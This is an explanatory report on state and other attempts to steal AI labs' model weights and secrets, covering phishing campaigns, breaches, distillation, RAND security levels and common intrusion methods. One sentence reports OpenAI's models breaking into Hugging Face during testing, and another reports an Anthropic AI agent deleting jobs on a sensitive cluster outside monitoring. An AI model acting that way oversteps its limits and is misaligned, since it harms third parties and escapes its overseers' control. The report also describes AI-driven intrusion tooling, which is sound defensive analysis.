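As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state breaking into an AI laboratory and copying its model weights or training code. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training code is the software that produces the weights. Two groups with suspected links to China have tried to deceive people who work on AI, but there is no public evidence that either succeeded. Outsiders have broken into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, but apparently not on behalf of a state.

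States have a strong reason to try to steal a model's weights, because the weights are the product itself and, unlike F5's code, don't have to be searched for a flaw to be useful. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that the models of Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state-backed hackers. This is a judgement about the companies' defences and does not mean that a model was stolen.

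The answer also depends on what counts as an AI laboratory. Microsoft trains AI models, but it didn't identify the repositories that Midnight Blizzard entered, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them contained AI work. Meta trains models too, and nobody has publicly identified the hackers who took some of its source code in 2026. North Korean intruders altered Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and UNC6508 included AI among its search terms. Neither case involved a known theft from a company that trains leading models.

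### The SugarGh0st emails

In May 2024, someone claiming to have trouble with an AI tool emailed fewer than ten people. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports that all of them appeared to be directly connected to one leading American AI organisation, which the firm did not name. The sender used a free email account, wanted to reach "technical personnel" and attached a compressed folder that supposedly explained the problem.

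Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages while SugarGh0st installed itself. SugarGh0st is a remote access trojan, malware that lets an intruder control a computer from elsewhere. It can record keystrokes, take screenshots and copy files. The malware wasn't technically sophisticated, but the lure suited its audience, since people who build a popular product expect complaints about it. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted that such a small and precise phishing campaign is rare.

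Five months later OpenAI disclosed that it was the target. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the company received a tip about the emails from a "credible source" and contacted the employees involved. It said the attempts had failed, with its existing security controls blocking the emails before they reached corporate inboxes.

That is good evidence about the corporate inboxes, but the group also wrote to employees' personal accounts, which a company's email filters don't normally cover. OpenAI did not explain what happened to those messages. The 3CX intrusion began on an employee's personal computer, so an infected home computer could also have been a way into OpenAI. There is no public evidence that anyone opened the file.

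#### Who sent them?

The attribution to China is weak because it is based on the operators' language and tools, which don't identify their employer. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the networking company Cisco, first described SugarGh0st in November 2023 and suggested that its operators used Chinese. Proofpoint found the same signs of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns but could not strengthen the attribution. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an old program that Chinese-speaking intruders have typically used.

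Proofpoint calls the group UNK_SweetSpecter, using the prefix "UNK_" for threat clusters it hasn't observed enough to give a permanent number. OpenAI described the group as a suspected China-based adversary, but relied partly on an unnamed source. Proofpoint supplied the image of the email that OpenAI published, so the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently.

The targets are better evidence of the group's aims than of its identity. Its few earlier campaigns had targeted an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. Proofpoint thought the group was now probably seeking unpublished information about generative AI.

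Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report on 8 May about American plans to limit China's access to this technology. The firm's list of malicious files shows that it first observed them that same day, which makes it less likely that the report prompted the emails. The group had probably started preparing before the report appeared, although it could have been reacting to earlier American restrictions.

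The senders also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned accounts that it found using the same servers as the email campaign. Their users had asked about known software flaws, themes that would interest government employees and names for attachments that filters wouldn't block. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave them nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). In both cases the hackers used a laboratory's product, which doesn't require breaking into the laboratory.

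### TA419

From 8 July 2026, American experts on AI policy received emails impersonating Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Later emails impersonated Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the campaign to a China-aligned group the firm calls TA419.

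*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the hackers' first email contained nothing malicious. It invited the recipient to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed. The hackers sent a link only to people who replied. It led through several other web addresses to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

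The Mabna Institute's fake library pages collected passwords, which would have been of little use against an account that also required a code from the owner's phone. TA419's page got around that protection by passing everything the victim typed, including the code, to Microsoft in real time, so the login succeeded. Microsoft then issued a session cookie, a piece of data that identifies a browser as already logged in. The group kept a copy, which let it open the account without logging in again. The page also ticked the "Keep me signed in" box for the victim, which made the stolen session last longer.

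Fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations received the July emails, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who runs a technology policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the invitation seemed "slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field about it and learned that the sender was an impostor. Parker knew of one other person who had received a suspicious message in her name. It isn't publicly known whether any recipient gave the group access to an account.

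#### Policy rather than models

*Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) lists the campaign's targets as experts at universities, think tanks and law firms, although some headlines made the campaign sound like an attack on AI companies. The headline *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) refers to an earlier approach in February 2026, when TA419 posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst. The group was exploiting Anthropic's reputation, which didn't require access to the company's systems. An analyst who works on AI policy would probably be glad to hear from Anthropic.

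The July targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy. People in such jobs may have draft proposals, or know which officials are asking for advice and what worries them. A government that expects new limits on the chips it can buy would find that useful. People in these jobs don't normally have access to model weights. Proofpoint told Reuters that the targeting suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

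#### How firm is the attribution?

Proofpoint cites TA419's malware, its servers and domains, and its choice of targets, which fits Chinese intelligence priorities. The firm traces the group back to at least April 2025 and has seen it target think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan. Greig reports that the group registered domains imitating the Heritage Foundation (an American think tank), the Japan-Taiwan Exchange Association and the office of Japan's defence minister.

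Those domains are some further evidence of Chinese sponsorship, because several governments would like to read the email of American AI experts, but fewer also have a strong interest in Japan's defence policy and its dealings with Taiwan. Still, this was the first public report on TA419, so there is no earlier work by other firms to compare it with. China is the most likely sponsor, but the public evidence doesn't identify an agency or a contractor. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and China has long denied cyberespionage.

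A year earlier, TA415 had also posed as a public figure to reach policy experts. Proofpoint tracks TA415 and TA419 separately, and their methods differed after the first email. TA415 tried to take control of the recipient's computer, while TA419 sought only the recipient's online account, which may be all an attacker needs to get a policy expert's correspondence.

### Intrusions by others

#### OpenAI's internal forum

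In July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The newspaper's sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 and informed the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI has not published its reasons for believing this. The executives may well have been right, but the FBI might have had information that could confirm or contradict their belief.

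After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote a memo to the board arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined.

The public learned of the OpenAI breach more than a year after it happened, and only because people talked to a newspaper. F5 had to tell investors about its intrusion, but OpenAI, as a private company, did not have the same duty. The lack of a confirmed state theft from an AI laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

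#### Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a disbanded US government body associated with Elon Musk, had founded the company a few months earlier. The agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software that other companies supply to Anthropic. Chowdhary reports that they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

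Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said that Cathedral never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The company said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws.

The two companies disagree about much of the rest. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's figure of 12 hours covers only the route that worked. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for outside researchers, but Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't disclose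 all of its testing and overstated what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic benefits if the result is reassuring, and Cathedral benefits if it is alarming because it sells security services and has contracts with at least three federal agencies.

An unnamed Trump administration official, quoted by Tangermann, argued that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That inference is reasonable for the business systems, which both companies agree Cathedral entered, but much weaker for the model weights, which no one says Cathedral reached.

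Business systems can still be valuable to a spy. Midnight Blizzard found secrets in Microsoft's email that helped it get into source-code repositories, and internal chat messages may contain secrets too. Records of pay and job offers could help an intelligence service decide which employees to approach. Cathedral was not trying to stay hidden for months, so its test can't show how far a patient intruder would have got.

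#### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

### Theft by employees and copying through outputs

An employee may be able to steal secrets without breaking in. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, he had copied to a personal account more than 2,000 confidential pages describing the chips and software in the data centres where the company trains and runs AI models. Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. The conviction therefore doesn't require proof that a Chinese agency recruited him. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI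 engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Tangermann mentions the case alongside fears of espionage and notes that the accused is a Saudi national, but a suspect's nationality is not evidence that a government was involved.

A company can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights or training code. In this method, called distillation, the company sends the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model may behave much like the original. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude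 Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of distilling Claude through fake accounts and proxy networks, which hide a user's location. Using fake accounts breaks a company's rules, but its servers send the answers as they would to any other customer.

Public discussion often blurs these distinctions. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) refers to China in its headline, but the agencies' warning concerns companies based there. Whether the Chinese government directed those companies is a separate question. In October 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna warned about Chinese theft of advanced AI models, which could mean stolen weights, distillation or both. The difference between stealing weights and distillation affects how a laboratory should protect itself, because limits on suspicious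 accounts can slow distillation but won't stop an intruder already inside the network or an engineer with a legitimate password.

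## How well could an AI laboratory withstand a capable state?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources and describes the security a laboratory would need to protect a model's weights from each. Laboratories and their critics now use the five security levels as a common scale.

### RAND's five levels

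RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or sending in soldiers. They judged that eight of these were probably beyond criminals but feasible for states.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it needs |
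|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-factor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Leading state groups, in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
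| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Weights cut off from all outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Levels four and five differ in how much the state wants the weights. RAND thought the top states could carry out level-four operations more than 100 times a year, whereas level five covers the few operations they care about most. It said in 2024 that level five was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

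Even a good defence can fail if a state keeps trying. If a laboratory stopped 90% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, a state that tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

States don't always need their best methods. Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an account without multi-factor authentication, which RAND calls for at security level one.

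### Why the top levels cost speed and convenience

At level three, researchers can use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. At level four, a company can no longer trust ordinary hardware and software for its most important protections, so it may have to change how it builds data centres. At level five, an engineer can't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault while customers wait.

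RAND's experts disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data were worth the trouble. Such limits give less protection when a service normally sends more data, which helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and a typical answer is three kilobytes. A cluster that sends 300 answers a second needs a limit of about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief would need 23 days to copy the weights, even using the whole connection. But a service that sends 100,000 answers a second needs about 300 megabytes a second, which is enough to copy the weights in under two hours. The company could limit each machine separately, but an intruder who controlled many machines could copy a different part of the weights from each.

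The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The experts mostly agreed about levels one and two but not about the top of the scale. A few believed that level three's measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a laboratory has reached level four or five would therefore be much harder to verify than a claim about level two.

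Confidential computing had overwhelming support. It protects data inside the processor while a program is using it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. In 2024 RAND thought this would be feasible soon, but the technology wasn't ready for everyday use.

### The December 2026 reviews

The *Financial Times* based its warning of 4 December 2026 about state hackers on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level three. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to individual models.

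Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China.

Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, which could not verify the newspaper's report.

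Anthropic's objection matters most for judging whether the company has reached level three. An outsider can't easily check who has access to the weights or whether the company would notice someone copying them, so the reviewers could have missed good defences or serious gaps. The objection matters less for the claim that Anthropic falls short of level four, because the company has said something very similar itself.

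Other outside estimates are close to the reviews. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts security at the leading AI companies at roughly level three. However, a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A laboratory that allowed this would fail even level two, which requires it to keep weights only on servers. The speaker named no company and expected the practice to decline.

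### What the laboratories say

#### Anthropic

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's *Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic's current protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days are "out of scope". Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers.

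Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's level three. In a 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised protection from some state attacks, namely those by programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It also promised protection from "basic" insider risk, but only from people without access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's level three is meant to stop insiders in general, so a company that only met Anthropic's standard could well fall just short of it.

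The August report lists ten controls on the weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, hardware security keys and hourly login checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. Two-person approval is typical of RAND's level three, and limits on outgoing data are closer to level four, so a laboratory can have some measures from a level it hasn't reached. Outsiders can't judge how well these controls work because Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

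Two incidents in the report give some idea of how security works in practice. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key that let them use several models for about two weeks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. Anthropic stopped this within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the model weights. In the other incident, an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring didn't cover the agent, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

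Neither incident shows that a spy could have stolen the weights. The contractors could use the models but not copy them, and monitoring AI agents is a different task from protecting the weights. But a company that misses its own agent's activity on a sensitive cluster may also miss an intruder's, especially if the intruder only copies data.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has kept its most capable models behind an online service. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it said that this kept the weights and source code "controlled". This prevents customers from downloading the weights, but an intruder inside the company's network doesn't need to go through the service. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for layered defences and independent security audits for the company's more dangerous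 models. It mainly describes types of control rather than the attackers they must stop, which makes it hard to compare with RAND's scale.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. Its 2025 versions recommend level two for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, level three for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level four for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for future models and don't show what level Google has reached. The framework also argues that one company's security does much less good if other developers don't match it.

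### Should laboratories have to reach a higher level?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could greatly improve their security and "should frankly be required to", as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She saw a mismatch between what the laboratories say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security.

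The best argument for a security requirement is that much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only because it is so good at cyberattacks. The more widely available Fable 5 has the same weights with more filters around them, so anyone who stole its weights could leave out the filters and get Mythos 5's abilities. A company deciding how much to spend on security has good commercial reasons to protect its investment, but it wouldn't suffer the harm from attacks on everyone else.

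Attackers are also improving, so measures that met level three in 2024 may no longer meet it. CyberScoop describes cases from an Anthropic report in which attackers used AI. In one, an attacker's automated search of network equipment software found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In another, intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Possible flaws aren't working attacks, but RAND treats access to large numbers of zero-days as a strength of states. If criminals can find them cheaply, laboratories will need some of level four's defences even against criminals.

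A requirement to reach level five immediately would make little sense if no laboratory could meet it. Rosen argues that companies also need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. That help may not be ready either. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

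A regulator would need more precise rules than RAND's levels, which were not designed as a legal standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an early attempt to write such rules for level five. RAND warned that some of the work for level five could take years, so a government that expects to need that level has to start well before the models that require it exist.

#### Would it slow research?

Stronger security would almost certainly slow an AI laboratory's work, at least at the top security levels. Rosen says that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. RAND likewise says that level four requires sacrificing much more productivity than the levels below it.

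RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates, so it is uncertain how much security measures would slow research. Good design could reduce the slowdown. Many researchers only need to run or adjust a model, and RAND thinks secure software for those tasks could greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for rules that take productivity into account.

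The objection is stronger against voluntary measures than against a common rule. A company that isolates its systems while its competitors don't may fall behind them. A national rule would slow its domestic competitors too, but foreign ones would not have to slow down. Governments would have to decide whether losing some speed is worse than risking the theft of the finished model.

#### Do ideas leak more easily than weights?

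In a later report, RAND extended its five security levels to "algorithmic insights" and found them far harder to contain than model weights, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A model's architecture, for example, which is the plan of how its parts fit together, is small enough for an engineer to remember. The hacker who entered OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 took details about the company's technology but reportedly never reached its models.

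That is a good reason to protect ideas better, but not to neglect the weights, because someone with a stolen idea still has to train a model. RAND cites estimates, both from 2024 or earlier, of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with stolen weights need only pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

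The size of the weights also makes them easier to guard. An intruder could send out a document describing a new training method in a single email, but copying several terabytes of weights takes time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

#### Do rivals catch up anyway?

Stolen weights lose much of their value once an equally capable model is free to download, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers see these models closing the gap with the United States. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

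But some of this progress may depend on American models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relied on capabilities extracted from them. If that is right, rivals would catch up more slowly without distillation. The committee has a political stake in the finding because it wants the government to punish this extraction, and part of its report is classified.

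Guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Anthropic tries to make those answers less useful for distillation by giving customers summaries of the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of this defence, models trained on its outputs gained clearly less ability in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company says the defence is "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it. It also expects blocking distillation to make theft more attractive, because there will be fewer other ways to get the model's abilities.

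Even if rivals do catch up, a thief gets the model's abilities months sooner. That might matter little if the model writes marketing copy, but if it can find flaws in widely used software, a few months could be enough to break into many systems before anyone else had found and fixed them.

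## Which methods recur across the cases, and what has stopped them?

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, but the intruders in the publicly known cases mostly used six methods. The table groups the main cases by how the intruders first got in. "Alleged" means the details come from an accusing government and no court or outside analyst has confirmed them. The table includes XZ Utils and ANU, although nobody has publicly established that a state was responsible for either.

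| Case | Way in | Means of staying | What they took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora | Message with a link to a malicious web page | Backdoor | Google's login code, reportedly | Google detected it; first clue unknown |
| Mabna Institute (alleged) | Fake library login pages | Stolen logins | 31.5 terabytes, much of it published | Unknown |
| ANU | Email that leaked a login when previewed | Base on an old machine | About 700 megabytes, contents unknown | Search of the network |
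| XZ Utils | Winning a maintainer's trust | Backdoor in two releases | Nothing known | An engineer looked into slow logins |
| SugarGh0st emails to OpenAI | Malware disguised as a user's complaint | None known | Nothing known | Email filters and an outside tip |
| TA415 | Fake request from a congressman | Visual Studio Code tunnel | Unknown | Proofpoint reported it; first clue unknown |
| TA419 | Fake invitation and login page | Copied session cookies | Unknown | Proofpoint reported it; first clue unknown |
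| PolinRider | Fake job tests | Altered coding tools | GitHub tokens | Unknown |
| Axios | Fake video call with a maintainer | Remote-control malware | Unknown | Outsiders noticed the bad releases |
| Mastra | Link that a maintainer clicked during a call | Second backdoor on chosen machines | Browsing history; otherwise unknown | Microsoft noticed releases published by hand |
| UNC6508 | Probably an old copy of REDCap | Malware that survived upgrades; a mail rule | Passwords; amount of email unknown | Google found it; first clue unknown |
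| Korean nuclear institute | Flaw in a VPN | Unknown | Unknown | The institute noticed; first clue unknown |
| F5 | Reportedly F5's own exposed software | Unknown | Code, notes on flaws, some customer files | F5 detected it; first clue unknown |
| National Time Service Center (alleged) | Flaw in a phone messaging service | Some of 42 reported tools | Phone contents and logins | Unknown |
| Cloudflare | Logins stolen from Okta | New account; Sliver | Probably 76 repositories | Alert about a new administrator |
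| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Guessed password on a test account | Applications that could open mailboxes | Email and secrets; amount of code unknown | Microsoft detected it; first clue unknown |
| 3CX | Another company's tampered program | Malware and stolen logins | Customers' system details and browser history | Customers' security products |
| Notepad++ | Hosting company's server | Logins for an internal service | Unknown | A user and researchers saw odd updates |
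| SolarWinds | Unknown | Tool on a build server; backdoor in updates | FireEye's hacking tools, Microsoft code and more | FireEye noticed an extra phone on an account |
| NSA and Huawei | Unknown | Unknown | Code, email and a customer list | Leaked NSA documents |
| Texas university (alleged) | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers' mailboxes | Unknown |
| Northwestern Polytechnical (alleged) | Unknown | Some of 41 reported tools | Passwords and network data | The university reported phishing emails |
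| ShadowCloud | Unknown | Backdoors that took orders from cloud services | Government and party files; full extent unknown | Kaspersky found the backdoors |

In ten of these 23 cases the intruders began by deceiving someone, although three of the ten (SugarGh0st, TA415 and TA419) have no confirmed victim. Four cases began or probably began with a software flaw, two began with a stolen or guessed login, and two began with a supplier. For the other five, nobody has published how the intruders got in.

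### Deceiving a person

A good lure is a request to do something that is already part of the target's work. Maintainers join video calls, job candidates take coding tests and scholars comment on drafts. These people also have legitimate access, so the intruders may not need to find a security flaw.

A phone call leaves much less for software to examine than an email, which leaves a copy, a sender's address and often a link to a recently registered domain. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) warns that automated controls are much less effective against live conversation. Sometimes the first visible trace is a change to the victim's account, such as the extra phone that FireEye's staff noticed.

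OpenAI's filters stopped the SugarGh0st emails sent to work addresses, and Alex Engler recognized TA419's invitation as fake by asking colleagues about it. Hardware security keys, small login devices that respond only to the genuine website, are more dependable. In 2022 attackers texted at least 76 Cloudflare employees a link to a fake company login page. Three typed in their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in without the employees' keys. The attackers were probably criminals, but a key would also have defeated TA419's login page if the account accepted no weaker login method.

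A security key doesn't protect someone who installs malware, as the axios maintainer did. It may not stop device code phishing either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a Russian espionage group used this method against cloud email accounts. Device codes let people sign in on a television or printer by typing a short code on another device. An intruder requests a code and persuades the victim to enter it on the genuine login page, which gives the intruder access to the account. Organisations that don't need this kind of login can switch it off.

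### Exploiting exposed or outdated systems

VPNs, email servers and survey tools often have to accept connections from outside, and attackers can use a flaw in one of them against any organisation that hasn't installed the fix. Many network devices also can't run endpoint protection, the software that watches computers for suspicious behaviour. *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* (Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord, 2026) describes attacks on these devices and on developers as the preferred route to quiet, long-term access.

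State groups often don't need a zero-day to break in. Britain's NCSC found that even state-linked intruders often exploited flaws that victims had been slow to fix (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

An intruder who gets in this way may leave a web shell, a changed system file or a connection to computers the device has no reason to contact. But the device may keep its logs only briefly, and an intruder who controls it can delete them. Mandiant recommends copying logs to a central store immediately and setting an alert for any device that unexpectedly stops sending them.

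Prompt updates keep out intruders who rely on known flaws, but they may not remove someone who is already inside. The Korean institute updated its VPN more than two weeks after the break-in, and UNC6508's malware copied itself into each REDCap upgrade.

Barriers inside a network have blocked intruders in at least two sets of attacks. At ANU, a routine firewall change happened to cut the intruder off for two weeks. More recently, endpoint protection blocked attackers using ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool, when they tried to reach the servers that control logins on a Windows network, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI also saw ARTEX list the Windows machines that lacked one company's endpoint protection, so leaving even a few computers unprotected is risky.

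### Reusing stolen secrets

An intruder with a stolen password has the owner's rights and looks like the owner. Mandiant reports that intruders who stay for more than a year often prefer genuine logins to custom malware. The Russian group in Anthropic's report used stolen VPN credentials to take over the central account server of a North African government technology authority, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records.

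The sign of an intrusion is usually a genuine account doing something unusual. At Cloudflare, an alert about a new administrator exposed the intruders even though nobody had recognised their tools. Prince and colleagues also credited access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with limiting how far the intruders could move.

When replacing stolen secrets, victims can miss some, as Cloudflare did. Secrets that expire quickly reduce the harm from such mistakes, but an intruder who still controls the owner's computer can steal each new one.

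### Coming through a supplier

Customers give a supplier's software or staff access to their systems, so an intruder who controls the supplier can bypass most of the customers' defences. Suppliers outside the software industry can be used in the same way. The Russian group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and changed the records that translate website names into numerical addresses. This sent guests' traffic to the group's own servers, where it had prepared malware for their phones and laptops. The group was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

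Some state groups also share access with each other. Lee and colleagues report that one China-aligned group breaks into an organisation and then lets another group use its access, an arrangement they call "Premier Pass-as-a-Service". This makes attribution harder, because investigators may find two groups' tools in one network, and removing the first group's tools may leave the second group inside.

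Tampered releases often differ from normal ones in ways that outsiders can notice. The tampered version of XZ slowed down logins, and Mastra's came from a person's account instead of the usual automated pipeline.

Quick action by the supplier can limit the damage. npm removed the altered axios releases in about three hours. In April 2025, China-aligned attackers tried to distribute malware through the server of a Taiwanese software company that serves many manufacturers. Lee and colleagues say that the company's early response prevented large-scale damage, but they don't describe the response.

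### Hiding in legitimate services

Intruders can send commands and stolen files through GitHub, OneDrive or Dropbox instead of a suspicious domain of their own. A software company can't easily block GitHub, and many research groups depend on OneDrive or Dropbox. Encryption also hides the contents from anyone watching the network. Lee and colleagues describe a group associated with North Korea's Kimsuky that sends details of infected computers to Dropbox and fetches further malicious scripts from private GitHub repositories. The group disables its sharing links soon afterwards to hide its traces.

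The network traffic may look normal, but investigators can check the infected computer to see which program is sending it. An unknown script contacting GitHub from an official's computer deserves a closer look, though the same traffic from a developer's Git program would be normal. Investigators can learn much more from the service's records, as they did from the ShadowCloud repositories.

Companies that run these services can cut off the intruders. GitHub removed ShadowCloud's 104 repositories, and Google disabled the Gmail account that collected UNC6508's stolen email. But closing an account leaves the malware on the victim's computer, and an intruder can often open another account. No company can remove the instructions that PolinRider stores on Ethereum.

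Organisations can also block features they don't use. A policy institute whose staff don't write software can probably block Visual Studio Code's remote tunnels, which TA415 tried to use, but a software company may need them.

### Routing traffic through hijacked home routers

An obfuscation network hides where an intrusion comes from by passing the traffic through other people's devices. Its operator infects large numbers of home routers and cameras, often old models that no longer get updates. The intruder connects to a rented server, which sends the traffic through one or more of these devices, the last of them near the victim. The victim's logs show only that last device, so the connection seems to come from an ordinary household.

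Connecting from an address inside the target's country defeats rules that block foreign logins, so such a rule would not have stopped UNC6508. Midnight Blizzard's use of home connections also let it spread its password guesses across many addresses, so no single address made enough attempts to stand out.

Blocking the addresses helps only briefly. Mandiant reported in 2024 that an address might belong to such a network for as little as 31 days, after which an innocent customer may be using it. Several groups may also share a network, so a matching address is weak evidence of who was responsible. An account that suddenly connects from an unfamiliar device is a better sign of an intrusion, even if the location looks right.

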